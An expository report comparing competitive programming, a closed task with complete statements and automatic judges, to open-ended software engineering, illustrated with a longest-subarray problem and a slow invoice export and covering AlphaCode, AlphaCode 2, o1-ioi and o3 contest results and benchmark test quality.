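# Competitive programming as a closed part of software engineering

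## What contest problems and software work ask for

Competitive programming is a sport in which people write short programs against the clock. Organisers set a handful of problems, each with an exact description of what a program must compute, and a computer scores the answers. The best-known contests are the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for school pupils, and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), in which 60,948 students from 103 countries took part in the 2026 season. The website Codeforces holds contests all year.

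Software engineering is the broader work of building programs that people use and maintaining them for years. Competitive programming and software engineering both involve writing code, and employers have long treated skill at contest-like puzzles as a sign of skill at the job. AI has called this practice into question. AI systems now beat the best human contestants. Their work on real codebases is strong and improving, but it is harder to measure and looks weaker to the people who maintain the code.

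The difference matters outside software too, because people who study the risks of AI dispute whether a system can be very capable at reaching goals within a bounded domain but not outside it. If it can, developers could get a great deal of useful work from powerful systems without building something that plans effectively in the world at large. But if whatever makes a system excellent within the domain also makes it effective elsewhere, the boundary gives much less protection than it appears to. Contest programming is a good place to look for evidence because it is a bounded part of a field that is otherwise open-ended, and AI systems have a long public record in both contests and wider software work.

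### How a contest runs

A contest problem starts with a statement that describes the input and the required output. The statement also limits how many numbers the input may contain, how large they may be, and how much time and memory the program may use. Contestants send their programs to the judge, which is also a program. The judge runs each submission on hidden tests, which are inputs that contestants cannot see, and returns a verdict.

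Mike Mirzayanov, the founder of Codeforces, posted formal rules on the site around 2012 that fix most details of a contest in advance. By default a round lasts two hours and has five problems, and everyone gets the problem statements at the same time. A solution is a single file of at most 64 kilobytes. It may not use the network, start other programs or touch any file that the problem does not name. It passes a test if it finishes without crashing, stays within the limits and prints the correct answer. If it fails, the contestant gets a short label such as "wrong answer" or "time limit exceeded" and the number of the failed test. During the round the judge uses only a small set of tests. The full set runs afterwards, and only a program that passes all of it counts as a solution. Teams at the ICPC's 2025 contest in Japan get even less feedback. Under the contest's *Judging Notes*, they learn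 one overall verdict and nothing about the separate inputs.

Contestants may ask the jury about an unclear problem statement. On Codeforces, the reply "no comments" can mean that the answer is already in the statement. The jury of the Baltic olympiad (BOI) asks contestants to rephrase any question that has no meaningful yes-or-no answer. A software project could not be run under these rules, but they work in contests because a well-made problem leaves no need for other kinds of questions.

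On Codeforces, contestants who have locked in their own answer to a problem may read the code of others in their group and propose an input that should make it fail. The system ignores any input that violates the limits in the problem statement. A contestant gains 100 points for a successful "hack" and loses 50 for a failed one.

Scoring varies by contest. On Codeforces, a problem loses 1/250 of its starting value every minute, and each earlier attempt deducts another 50 points. ICPC contests rank teams by the number of problems solved and then by total time. CERC's *General rules*, for the Central European regional, add 20 minutes for every rejected attempt at a problem the team eventually solves. The IOI gives contestants three tasks in five hours on each of two days and awards partial credit. All these contests base scores on the judge's output and the clock, with no marks for readable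 code.

Codeforces also uses contest results to give each contestant a rating like those in chess. The gap between two ratings predicts how often one contestant will finish ahead of the other, and a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. After each round, the site raises the ratings of those who beat the prediction and lowers the rest. A rating of about 2,700 is elite human level. Software engineering has no comparable number, which is one reason AI developers have liked to report Codeforces ratings.

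### A contest problem, worked through

A small, standard contest problem gives the program a bound S and a list of up to 200,000 positive integers, each no larger than one billion. The program must print the length of the longest contiguous run of numbers whose sum is at most S, or 0 if every number is larger than S. The time limit is two seconds.

The obvious method is to try every starting point with every end point. There are 200,000 choices for each, which makes 4 × 10¹⁰ pairs. A careful programmer skips the half that end before they start and keeps a running total, so that each remaining pair takes one addition, but that still leaves 2 × 10¹⁰ steps. A judging machine performs roughly 10⁸ to 10⁹ simple steps a second, so the program needs at least 20 seconds, which exceeds the two-second limit.

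The program can give up on a starting point as soon as the total passes S, since further positive numbers can only increase it, and on many inputs this saves a lot of time. But the problem's author will have thought of this and will include a test with 200,000 ones and S set to 100,000. Each of the first 100,000 starting points then takes 100,000 steps, a total of 10¹⁰ steps for the first half of the list. Such tests are normal practice. InfO(1) Cup's *Rules*, for example, provide for tests that separate efficient solutions from slower ones, with the smallest tests easy enough for any reasonable correct program. In a contest with partial credit, the all-pairs program might collect the points for lists of up to 2,000 numbers, where it has only four million pairs to try, but on Codeforces it gets no points.

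The method that works uses two markers, left and right, and keeps the sum of the numbers between them.

1. Move the right marker forward one place and add the number there to the sum.
2. While the sum is greater than S, subtract the number at the left marker and move that marker forward one place.
3. If the run between the markers is the longest so far, record its length. Go back to step 1 until the list ends.

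Suppose the list is 4, 2, 1, 6, 1, 1 and S is 8. The right marker takes in 4, 2 and 1, for a sum of 7 and a length of 3. Adding the 6 makes the sum 13, so the left marker drops the 4 and then the 2, leaving 1 and 6. The next 1 brings the sum to 8 and the length back to 3. The last 1 makes the sum 9, so the left marker drops the first 1, which leaves 6, 1, 1 and an answer of 3.

This method never misses a longer run because the numbers are positive, so extending a run always increases its sum. Once the run from some starting point goes over S, every longer run from that point does too, and the program can abandon that starting point for good. Neither marker ever moves backwards, and each moves at most 200,000 times, so the program needs at most 400,000 moves, compared with tens of billions of steps for the first method.

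The solution works only because the statement says the numbers are positive. If the list could include negative numbers, the contestant would need a different algorithm. The limits matter too. 200,000 numbers of up to a billion can add up to 2 × 10¹⁴, and an ordinary 32-bit integer holds only about 2 × 10⁹, so a program that uses one will print wrong answers on large inputs. But a contestant can work all of this out from the statement. Contestants also have some choice of method. A program that builds a table of cumulative sums and runs a binary search for each starting point takes about 3.5 million steps and also passes. Contest organisers mostly don't set the limit so tight that only the best possible program passes; IOI's *Contest Rules* for 2025 mention limits of double what the expected solution needs.

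### A slow export

Programmers keep most professional software in a repository, which stores the code and the history of its changes. A repository usually has a list of issues, which are bug reports or requests for new features. To address an issue, someone edits a copy of the code and proposes the change in a pull request. The maintainers, who decide what enters the repository, may then merge the change, send it back for more work or reject it.

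Imagine a small firm with an online invoicing program. One morning an issue appears whose entire text is "export is slow for some users". Here is some of what the person who picks it up must find out or decide:

- Which users have the problem, and what they have in common. It could be the size of their accounts, or their country, or an old browser.
- Which export they mean. The program can produce spreadsheets, printable documents and a nightly file for an accounting package.
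- What "slow" amounts to, and whether it was always so or began with last month's release.
- Whether the fault is in this repository at all, and not in the database server or the customer's office network.
- How to reproduce it, if it shows up only with real customers' records and the fixer has no permission to read those.
- How fast would be fast enough.
- What has to stay as it is. Some customer may have a script that depends on the order of the columns, and nobody will have written that down.

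Suppose the programmer asks around for a day and learns that the slow accounts each hold about 50,000 invoices, and that the code sends the database a separate query for every invoice. At two milliseconds per query, the queries for one account take 100 seconds. The programmer now has a task that resembles a contest problem, which is to get the same data with one query.

The programmer still has to choose how to fix the export. A single large query loads every invoice into memory, and the server may crash when ten customers export at once. Writing the file piece by piece avoids this, but an error halfway through leaves the customer with a truncated file that looks complete. The program could instead prepare the file in the background and email a link, but this changes a process customers are used to and exposes financial records to anyone to whom the link is forwarded. The choice depends on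 which drawbacks the firm and its customers would rather accept, so no option is correct in the way that 3 was correct above. The maintainer may also reject a good pull request because the firm plans to replace the export code next month.

### What makes a task closed

The two examples differ in several ways. In this report, a task is closed if it meets five conditions: it has a complete statement, it comes with all the information needed, an automatic judge makes the final decision, the work has no effects outside the judge, and the task ends at the verdict.

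| Condition | Longest run | Slow export |
|---|---|---|
| Complete statement | Yes | No: "slow" and "some users" need working out |
| All needed information supplied | Yes, in the statement and its limits | No: it is in logs, customers' accounts and colleagues' heads |
| Automatic final judge | Yes | No: tests may help, but a maintainer decides |
| No effects outside the judge | Yes | No: customers get different files, and the server a different load |
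| Ends at the verdict | Yes | No: the firm must live with the change |

A contest problem's statement gives every fact about the problem that a contestant needs, but not the skill to solve it. The statement of the longest-run problem does not hint at the two markers, so the contestant has to know the technique or invent it. Mirzayanov's rules let contestants consult internet sources during a round, provided they do not copy somebody else's code.

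A final verdict can still be wrong, because a judge runs a finite number of tests and accepts any program that passes them all, even a faulty one. Contestants may therefore be tempted to write for the tests instead of the problem. The IOI's scientific committee (ISC) has a policy on contestants who use the judge's feedback to extract the hidden test data and then build programs around those cases, which the olympiad's rules class as cheating. Codeforces disqualifies anyone who deliberately tries to destabilise its judging system. So organisers rely partly on prohibitions to keep the task closed. The ban on network access exists because a submitted program runs on a real machine and could otherwise do more than solve the problem.

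Repository work can come closer to being closed than the export example does. A good issue may include the exact input that triggers a fault, the expected output and an automatic test that currently fails. Together, these nearly amount to a complete problem statement and an automatic judge. But once maintainers merge the change, people run it, and later programmers have to read it and build on it. Removing those consequences as well would require working on a frozen copy of the repository and throwing the result away.

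Closed tasks are also convenient for training AI. Reinforcement learning (RL) strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward during training, and in programming the reward usually comes from passing tests. An automated contest judge can grade millions of attempts, and a failed attempt harms nobody. The slow export has no such signal. The closest substitute is that the customer stops complaining, which can happen for many reasons.

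### Lehman's types of program

The software researcher Meir Lehman drew a similar distinction in *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (1980), which sorts programs by their relation to the world. In an S-type program, a specification formally defines what the program does, and the programmer's "sole concern" is a correct solution to the problem as stated. An E-type program serves to "mechanize a human or societal activity", and Lehman argues that it becomes part of the world it models. An E-type program can be useless even if it satisfies its specification, and it can serve people well while violating it.

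*Lehman's SPE-classfication* (Expressions of Change, 2017) collects Lehman's examples. The S-type examples include finding the lowest common multiple of two integers and placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Either would make an easy contest problem. Operating systems, inventory control and stock trading are E-type. Lehman also had an intermediate P-type, for programs such as chess players, whose problem can be stated exactly but solved only by approximation.

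Twenty years later, in *Evolution in Software and Related Areas*, Lehman and Ramil placed S-type programs in an "abstract and closed" domain and compared their specifications to contracts. Once the program satisfies the specification, the supplier has done the job. If the results disappoint the users, they must draw up a new specification, and the program written to meet it is by definition a new one. The verdict on a contest entry for the longest-run problem likewise depends on whether the program meets the specification, not on whether its answer is useful.

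E-type programs never reach that point. Lehman's explanation is partly that stating the problem takes judgement, and people discover only in use that they judged badly, and partly that the world changes by itself. Lehman and Ramil argue in *An Approach to a Theory of Software Evolution* that a specification leaves out most properties of the world, which amounts to assuming they don't matter. This is harmless until one of those properties changes. The slow export fits this explanation. When the firm's largest customer had 300 invoices, one query per invoice took 0.6 seconds, and nobody had any reason to mention it. The export became slow as the customers grew, although the code stayed the same.

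The remaining part is feedback. Lehman and Ramil (2003) write in *Software Evolution* that developing, installing and using a system changes both the activity it supports and the setting in which it runs. If the fixer gets the export down to two seconds, customers who used to export once a month may set up scripts to do it every hour. The load on the database then climbs, and someone files a new issue, even though the repair was sound.

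Lehman's early data came largely from one IBM operating system, and critics have long complained that the evidence was too thin to support his "laws" of software evolution. Neamtiu, Xie and Chen later tested eight of these laws on nine open-source projects with 705 releases in total. Only two, continuing change and continuing growth, held for every project. The contrast with contests depends on the law of continuing change, so the weaker support for the other six laws does not affect it.

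Lehman's 1980 paper also holds that an E-type program can always be divided further, until every part is something a programmer can write as an S-type program. If so, invoicing software is made of pieces much like contest problems, and a system that is superb at contest problems could write every one of them. This is probably the best reason to expect contest skill to be useful in much of software engineering. But somebody has to choose the division and write the specifications, and Lehman regards the resulting parts as complete and correct only for the moment. In the export example, "fetch these 50,000 invoices with one query" is one such part. It might take an hour to write, after a day spent finding out that it was needed.

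## How AlphaCode searched among candidate programs

AlphaCode, which the AI laboratory DeepMind presented in 2022, was the first AI system to do about as well in programming contests as a typical human entrant. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) tested it on ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 entrants. On average, 54.3% of the entrants did better than AlphaCode. The team estimated its rating at 1238, far below the elite level of about 2,700. With a gap that large, the odds are more than 4,000 to one that an elite contestant would finish ahead of it.

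The same rating placed AlphaCode above 72% of the people who had entered a contest in the previous six months. Li and colleagues suspect this figure looks better because strong contestants enter more often, which makes the field in any one contest tougher than the membership as a whole. The team also submitted AlphaCode's programs only after the contests had ended, and calculated when they would have been ready if 7,500 of Google's AI chips had run throughout. Depending on the assumptions about timing, between 48.4% and 77.2% of entrants would have beaten it. With ten submissions allowed per problem, it mostly solved easy problems rated 800 to 1300, and the hardest it solved was rated 1700.

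### From a million programs to ten

AlphaCode wrote a huge number of programs and discarded nearly all of them. It wrote them with a language model, a neural network that learns by predicting the next piece of a text. The first stage of training used 715.1 GB of public code in twelve programming languages, from a July 2021 snapshot of the code-hosting site GitHub. A network with only this training could solve very few contest problems, but combining it with training on contest code raised the share of a held-out problem set that a small version of AlphaCode solved from 10.5% to 21.5%.

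The contest code came from CodeContests, a dataset the team assembled partly from Codeforces. Its training portion has 13,328 problems, most with hundreds of human submissions, both right and wrong. The team labelled each submission as correct or incorrect in the network's input, and after training always prompted it for a correct one. Because contestants publish their solutions online, the team used only training data older than the held-out problems. To check this precaution, they tried one solution from every training problem on the held-out ones. These copied solutions solved 4.1% of the held-out problems when the data was split randomly and none when it was split by date.

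For each new problem, AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. To vary the programs, the team attached random hints to the request, such as a difficulty rating or the name of a technique. The hints affected how many programs were correct. On one problem about prime numbers, about 2,000 attempts with the hint "number theory" produced 29 correct programs, while the same number with "brute force" produced 9.

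Most contest statements include at least one example of an input with its correct output. AlphaCode ran every program on these examples and kept those that got them right. With its largest network, an average of 0.73% passed, or about 7,300 out of a million. The number varied widely between problems, from tens of thousands for some to none out of a million for 9 of 117 held-out problems.

That still leaves far too many programs, since contests penalise wrong attempts and the team allowed itself only ten submissions per problem. Many of the survivors are also the same solution written in different ways, so picking ten at random would waste submissions. The team therefore trained a second network to generate new inputs, and ran up to 8,192 survivors on 50 of them. It then grouped programs that printed the same outputs into clusters, which did not require the correct outputs, since nobody knew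 them. AlphaCode submitted one program from each cluster, starting with the largest. This probably works because correct programs tend to behave alike, while wrong ones can be wrong in many ways.

Suppose the problem is the longest-run problem from the previous section, and its example is the list 4, 2, 1, 6, 1, 1 with S equal to 8, for which the answer is 3. A faulty program that considers only runs starting at the first number takes 4, 2 and 1 and prints 3, so it passes the filter. If one of the generated inputs is the list 9, 1, 1 with the same S, the two-marker program prints 2 and the faulty program prints 0, so they land in different clusters. However, the slow program that tries all pairs also prints 2. Unless some generated input is large enough to expose its slowness, it shares a cluster with the two-marker program, and AlphaCode may submit either one.

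Choosing ten submissions from a million programs means keeping one in 100,000. On the held-out problems, the largest network with clustering solved 21.0% when it wrote 1,000 programs per problem, 26.2% with 10,000, 31.8% with 100,000 and 34.2% with a million. Writing a thousand times as many programs raised the solve rate by about 13 percentage points. Clustering accounted for 2.4 points of the 34.2%, or about three problems.

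AlphaCode often wrote a correct program but failed to submit it, so a better way of choosing among its programs would have helped more. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a newer model that wrote 64 programs for each problem in a collection of contest-style problems. Choosing one program at random solves 66.2% of the problems, and a perfect choice would solve 86.3%. The published figure for a method credited to AlphaCode, which compares programs on generated inputs, is 70.4%.

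### What the search needs from a task

Training on public code is the only one of these steps that applies unchanged to ordinary software work. The others depend on contest problems being closed tasks.

The search depends on a complete problem statement. Li and colleagues reworded a problem in several ways and measured what share of a smaller network's programs were correct. The share was 17.1% with the original wording, 19.4% with a wordier version, and 0.03% with an underspecified one. A bug report such as "Export is slow for some users" is far more underspecified than anything on Codeforces.

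Filtering needs examples of the wanted behaviour. A repository usually has tests, but they mostly check that the software still does what it did before. The invoicing program passed its tests while the export was slow, so a change that does nothing would pass them too. The filter has an equivalent in a repository only when somebody has already written a test that fails because of the fault, and writing one for the slow export requires first finding out what the fault is.

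The time needed for testing also matters. A contest program is one file that runs in a second or two. If a project's tests take ten minutes, running them on a million candidate changes takes 19 years of machine time. Using more computers can shorten the wait, but it doesn't help if the project lacks the tests needed to check a change.

Clustering assumes that two programs with the same outputs are interchangeable. In a contest this is true apart from speed and memory. In the slow export example, the single large query and the file written piece by piece normally give the same result, so AlphaCode's method would treat them as duplicates and pick one. But they fail in different ways, and the size of a cluster doesn't indicate which failure the firm would rather risk.

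The judge tests as many submissions as the rules allow. When the team lifted its limit of ten submissions, the share of entrants who beat AlphaCode fell from 54.3% to 48.8%, but the average number of submissions per solved problem rose from 2.4 to 28.8. On one easy problem, AlphaCode submitted 359 wrong programs before a correct one. Codeforces gives penalty points for wrong submissions but keeps testing new ones, whereas no software maintainer would read 359 bad pull requests to get to a good one.

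### Wrong programs that pass

Even in a closed task, the search depends on the quality of its tests. AlphaCode's contest placements are reliable in this respect because Codeforces's own judge produced the verdicts. For everyday research, though, the team needed tests it could run itself, and Codeforces does not show outsiders the full text of tests longer than about 400 characters. Li and colleagues took 50 problems that one of their networks had apparently solved, based on the tests they could collect, and read one accepted program for each. They found that 62% of the programs were wrong. The rates for APPS and HumanEval, two datasets other researchers were using, were 60% and 30%.

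The team built CodeContests partly to stop wrong programs from being accepted. They made new tests by altering old inputs, for instance by changing a number slightly or swapping two characters, and kept a new input only if 30 correct programs all gave the same output for it. They also dropped held-out problems that had too few tests. The average number of tests per problem rose from 12.4 to 203.7, and the share of accepted programs that were wrong fell to 4%.

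But if programs that are correct but too slow also count as failures, the share was still 46%. In the longest-run problem, for example, an input of 400 characters cannot hold 200,000 numbers, and small alterations don't make it much longer, so such tests would never catch the all-pairs program. The weakness shows up in the results, where AlphaCode's largest network apparently solved 7.8% of the held-out problems rated 2400 to 2700 but 31.6% of the far harder ones rated 3200 to 3500. The team attributes this to slow programs and to the top group having only eight problems. On a second held-out set, the network solved none of the hardest problems.

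Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, checked 1.18 million of the new tests and found that only 67.1% obeyed the limits in the problem statement. On more than 4,000 problems, the tests rejected at least nine in ten of the submissions known to be correct, both because of the illegal inputs and because CodeContests accepted only one answer to problems that have several. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports the same trouble in the test set, where 35 of 122 problems had supposedly correct solutions that failed. These errors make a system look worse than it is, while the lack of large tests makes it look better, so AlphaCode's 34.2% could be too low or too high.

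Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *CodeContests-O* that the original tests reject 81.5% of wrong programs, and *CodeHacker* (2026) reports 76% to 78% on a sample of 2,000 problems, so roughly a fifth of wrong programs get through. The 4% above is a different measure, the share of accepted programs that turned out to be wrong, and it comes from held-out problems that had more than twice as many generated tests as the training problems. The later audits started from programs known to be wrong and covered much more of the dataset.

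Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AetherCode* that weak tests and overly easy problems had led researchers to overrate AI systems. Their benchmark contains 456 problems from olympiads and collegiate contests. They judged each problem's tests by how well they separated correct programs from incorrect ones, using more than 30,000 human solutions, with at least 5 correct and 20 incorrect for every problem. Automatically generated tests caught 89.9% of the incorrect solutions. To catch the rest, the team recruited 67 experienced competitive programmers, who wrote tests aimed at those particular solutions. Reviewers with at least three ICPC gold medals each then looked for remaining gaps.

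The finished tests accept every correct solution in the collection and reject every incorrect one. That is a much higher standard than CodeContests met, although the tests might still miss mistakes that nobody in the collection made. The best system in the original evaluation solved 35.5% of the problems at the first attempt, but that evaluation used models from 2025, which newer ones have since overtaken. A more lasting finding is that good checking took a lot of expert labour, even in a field where checking is supposed to be automatic.

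Online judges also accept some incorrect programs, though on a smaller scale. Deng and colleagues used 1,046 submissions that had passed one online judge's standard tests before another user found an input that made each one fail. Benchmarks built from repositories have had faulty tests too.

### AlphaCode 2

DeepMind, by then called Google DeepMind, introduced AlphaCode 2 in December 2023. According to the *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023), the system kept AlphaCode's sequence of steps but replaced the networks with versions of Gemini Pro, a general-purpose language model. The team trained these further on about 15,000 contest problems and 30 million human programs, and had them write only in C++. It tested the system on 77 problems from 12 Codeforces contests, each with more than 8,000 entrants.

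| | AlphaCode | AlphaCode 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs written per problem | Up to 1 million | Up to 1 million |
| Share passing the example tests | 0.73% | About 5% |
| Programs left after filtering | About 7,300 | About 50,000 |
| Most submissions per problem | 10 | 10 |
| Share of the 77 problems solved | 25% | 43% |
| Share of entrants beaten (estimate) | 46% | 85% |

The comparison of filtering figures is rough because AlphaCode's come from its own held-out problems. But AlphaCode 2 needed only about 100 programs per problem to match AlphaCode's performance with a million. Most of the gain therefore came from writing better programs rather than from the size of the search.

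AlphaCode 2 also chose differently among the surviving programs. It kept the ten largest clusters, and a second Gemini model, trained to estimate whether a program is correct, picked the most promising program from each. Later work suggests that better selection could help a lot. On the 64-program test described above, where a perfect choice would solve 86.3% of the problems, a trained checker from Deng and colleagues reached 84.6%, though with more computation than the older methods.

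Contest problems are closed in the sense that what counts as a solution is fixed in advance. Google DeepMind calls them "open-ended" because their statements do not specify a method. AlphaCode 2 depended on this fixed standard for solutions as much as AlphaCode had. Google DeepMind says that AlphaCode 2 needed a lot of trial and error, cost too much to run at scale and relied heavily on being able to filter out obviously bad programs. When human programmers supplied extra properties to filter by, it did better than 90% of entrants. OpenAI's o1-ioi, built for the 2024 informatics olympiad, still used a similar procedure to choose its submissions.

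## OpenAI's o1-ioi and o3 at the informatics olympiad

OpenAI went much further than AlphaCode 2 had in shifting from searching harder to writing better programs. In 2024 it entered the International Olympiad in Informatics with o1-ioi, a system that had a lot of contest-specific machinery built around the model. It later gave the same problems to a newer model, o3, which scored far higher with almost none of that machinery. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes both attempts and reports how models from the same series did on ordinary software work.

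### Training on verdicts

Both o1-ioi and o3 grew out of o1, a language model that OpenAI announced in September 2024. Before it answers, o1 writes a chain of thought, which is written reasoning that can be very long. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make this reasoning more useful.

OpenAI has not published the details, but in the general scheme for problems with checkable answers, the model writes a chain of thought and then a program, and a judge runs the program on tests. Nobody has to grade the reasoning itself, because training adjusts the network to make everything the model wrote in that attempt, including the reasoning, slightly more likely in future if the program passes and less likely if it fails.

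Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at the longest-run problem. In 80 of them it starts coding at once, and 4 of those programs pass. In the other 20 it first works out how many steps its method would take, and 10 pass. The step count appears in 10 of the 14 rewarded attempts but only 20 of the 100 overall, so training makes it more common. Over a huge number of problems, training reinforces any habit that tends to come before a correct program. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) mentions several that o1 picked up, such as correcting its own mistakes, breaking a hard step into easier ones, and dropping an approach that isn't working. These habits take extra text, which is probably why the reasoning gets long. OpenAI also found that o1 did better the longer it spent on a question, so test-time compute became a second way to improve performance, besides more training.

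### The machinery around o1-ioi

To prepare o1 for the olympiad, El-Kishky and colleagues resumed its reinforcement learning with an emphasis on hard programming problems, and trained it to write C++ in the olympiad's format. They then built a procedure for choosing what to submit, which resembles AlphaCode's but also exploits the olympiad's scoring. Each problem is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks with easier limits or special conditions. For example, a subtask of the longest-run problem might limit the list to 2,000 numbers. Contestants keep their best score on each subtask.

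1. The team made a separate version of the problem statement for each subtask, leaving out the others.
2. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask. (The paper elsewhere gives the same figure per problem.)
3. The model also wrote programs that generate random inputs, and other programs that check whether an input obeys the limits. The team kept an input if at least 75% of the checkers accepted it. It then ran the candidate programs on these inputs and put programs with identical outputs into the same cluster.
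4. A scoring function, itself learned from data, estimated the quality of each program. Programs lost points for failing the examples in the statement or making errors on the generated inputs. A cluster's score was the average for its programs, minus a penalty for each earlier submission from that cluster.
5. The system submitted up to 50 programs per problem, taking the subtasks in turn and starting with the hardest. Once it had solved a subtask, it stopped working on it. It also discarded candidates for any broader subtask if their outputs disagreed with the accepted solution.

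The vote in step 3 guards against illegal inputs, which had been a problem in AlphaCode's dataset. People designed all of these steps, and they set the scoring weights by simulating earlier olympiads. Tossaporn Saengja, who won a bronze medal at the 2013 olympiad and later coached contestants, notes in *o1-ioi and o3 in competitive programming* that humans commonly work on a problem subtask by subtask. The team gave o1-ioi contest strategy that a human contestant has to learn.

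### The olympiad scores

o1-ioi took part in the 2024 olympiad under the contestants' own limits, including 50 submissions per problem. It finished in the 49th percentile, which according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score* was just short of a bronze medal. OpenAI reran the problems with a much looser limit on submissions, and later with o3.

| System | Submissions per problem | How the team chose them | Points out of 600 |
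|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | At random (average) | 156 |
| o1-ioi, in the olympiad | 50 | Clustering and scoring | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | No selection | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | Most test-time compute | 395.64 |

The hand-built procedure thus added 57 points. The third score is above the gold medal threshold, but it mainly shows what o1-ioi could write, since the judge's scores alone determined which programs counted. Even then, the system solved only one problem completely. An OpenAI researcher who posts on Codeforces as yummy published the best programs, which scored 100, 79.64, 71.5, 44, 37 and 30. One reader suspected that the second-best program used a faulty idea and had passed the grader after thousands of tries, but decided on a closer look that it was correct.

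o3 came to the problems after the event, though the olympiad took place later than the cut-off for its training data. It received the original problem statements, without the division into subtasks, and wrote 1,024 programs for each problem. The team submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. This is still a selection rule that people chose, but it contains no knowledge of the olympiad.

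Saengja thinks o1-ioi could already produce many of the solutions, since a search through 10,000 programs could find them, and that further reinforcement learning made the model produce them more readily. This explains much of the improvement but can't explain all of it, because o3 with 50 submissions beat o1-ioi with 10,000.

### Special-purpose and general training

El-Kishky and colleagues conclude that scaling up general-purpose reinforcement learning is a more robust path than building techniques for one domain. Their results show that a better general model can overtake a weaker model with expert help, but they don't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the help. According to OpenAI (2025), developing o3 took roughly ten times as much computation for reinforcement learning as before. The paper has no test of o3 with the expert help given to o1-ioi, or of o1 with o3's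 training budget.

Generating many solutions and selecting which to submit still helps weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) combined large-scale sampling, clustering, ranking and round-robin submission to reach gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download.

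"General-purpose" here means that OpenAI did not build o3 only for contests. It does not imply that o3 had never practised for them. During training, the team measured o3's progress on a set of problems mostly from Codeforces's second division, and moved to harder first-division problems when o3 became very good at those. OpenAI seems to have believed its own conclusion, since its 2025 olympiad entry used no specially trained model. For that year's ICPC, Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the system chose its submissions without any purpose-built harness.

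### A slow program to check a fast one

o1-ioi's tests were part of the procedure its designers had built. When a Codeforces user asked about this in September 2024, yummy hoped that a model would one day do its own stress testing "without human heuristics on top". o3 did so within months.

In an example from El-Kishky and colleagues, o3 writes a fast program whose correctness is hard to verify, then a second, brute-force program that is slow but simple. It runs both on the same inputs and compares the outputs. If they differ, at least one program is wrong, usually the fast one. OpenAI's Ananya Kumar, quoted by R&D World, says that nobody explicitly programmed such behaviour and that the model "just organically learns to do these things". Reinforcement learning on verdicts is an obvious reason it would, since an attempt is more likely to pass if the model catches its own bugs.

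The longest-run problem shows how useful this is. Suppose the two-marker program mistakenly moves the left marker when the sum equals S, as well as when it is greater. On the example list of 4, 2, 1, 6, 1, 1 with S equal to 8, it still prints the correct answer, 3, so the example does not reveal the mistake. But on the list 5, 3 with the same S, it prints 1, while the all-pairs program prints the correct answer, 2. The all-pairs program is too slow for 200,000 numbers, but a list of ten numbers has only 55 possible runs, so a computer can compare the two programs on thousands of short random lists in a moment.

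All this depends on the task being closed. Because the problem statement is complete, o3 can write a slow program that follows the definition directly and is correct by construction. The stated limits define which inputs are legal, so o3 can generate any number of them. If two programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one is wrong, and running a wrong program thousands of times does no harm.

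In the slow export example, the old code can serve as a partial reference too. It produces the right file slowly, so a programmer can check that the new code produces the same file, as professional programmers do all the time. But nobody has a reference program for anything beyond the file's contents, so the comparison can't establish whether the server will handle ten exports at once or whether customers will mind getting a link by email.

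### Rating a contestant that never competed

An olympiad has only six problems, so El-Kishky and colleagues also estimated the models' Codeforces ratings. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without o1's training in reasoning, got 808, and o1 got 1,673. Extra contest training brought o1-ioi to 1,807, and the full selection procedure raised that to 2,214. o3 got 2,724, which would put it among the world's 200 best active contestants, although the very best people still solved clearly more problems.

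o3 had not entered any of the contests behind this number. The team took 12 past rounds, all later than o3's training data, and simulated its participation. For each problem o3 wrote 1,162 programs, and a learned scoring function picked ten to submit. The problem counted as solved if any of the ten passed the full tests. The team then gave o3 the median score of the people who had solved that problem with the same number of failed attempts, and worked out where its total would have placed it in the real standings.

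The last step turns places into a rating. Under the Codeforces system, a rival rated rᵢ finishes ahead of a contestant rated r with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((r − rᵢ)/400)).

Adding up this probability for every rival gives the number of people expected to finish ahead of the contestant. *CODEELO* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) finds the rating r at which that sum matches the model's actual place in a contest. OpenAI's team used the same probabilities but chose the single rating that best fitted the model's places in all 12 rounds.

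Suppose 1,000 people enter a contest, 900 of them rated 1,900 and 100 rated 2,700, and 50 finish ahead of the model. A model rated 2,700 would be expected to finish behind 59 people, and one rated 2,750 behind about 50, so the model's rating for that contest is about 2,750. If 150 people had finished ahead, it would have been about 2,350. In a crowded field, one missed problem can lower a contestant's rank by a hundred places, so a rating from a single contest doesn't mean much.

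OpenAI announced a rating of 2,727 for o3 in December 2024, two months before it published the method, and contestants were suspicious. A Codeforces user called di_z complained that nobody knew which problems o3 had solved or whether they were new, and proposed letting OpenAI's models enter live rounds. Another contestant, raoxj (2024), argued in *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models* that because Codeforces rewards speed, a model that answers instantly could outscore people who solve harder problems. According to raoxj's figures for recent first-division rounds, such a model could reach 2,727 by always solving problems rated 1,600 to 1,700 and solving those rated 2,100 to 2,400 about 60% to 80% of the time.

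The paper largely answers raoxj. The team gave o3 the median human score, which removes most of its speed advantage, and says that using its real speed on a large cluster would have produced a higher rating. o3 solved problems rated 3,300 and 3,400 but failed one rated 2,000, for which only one of its 1,162 programs was correct. To address the concern about old problems, the team searched the training data for close matches as an extra check on the dates. The simulation still differed from a real round in that, for instance, o3 saw the result of the full tests after each failure, whereas people see only the preliminary tests during a round.

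The rating also depends on the amount of sampling. o3 solved 73 of the 102 problems, but on 11 of those, ten of its programs picked at random would more likely than not all have failed. The 2,724 rating therefore applies to o3 with a thousand attempts per problem and a good way of choosing among them, and a user who asks the model only once gets weaker performance.

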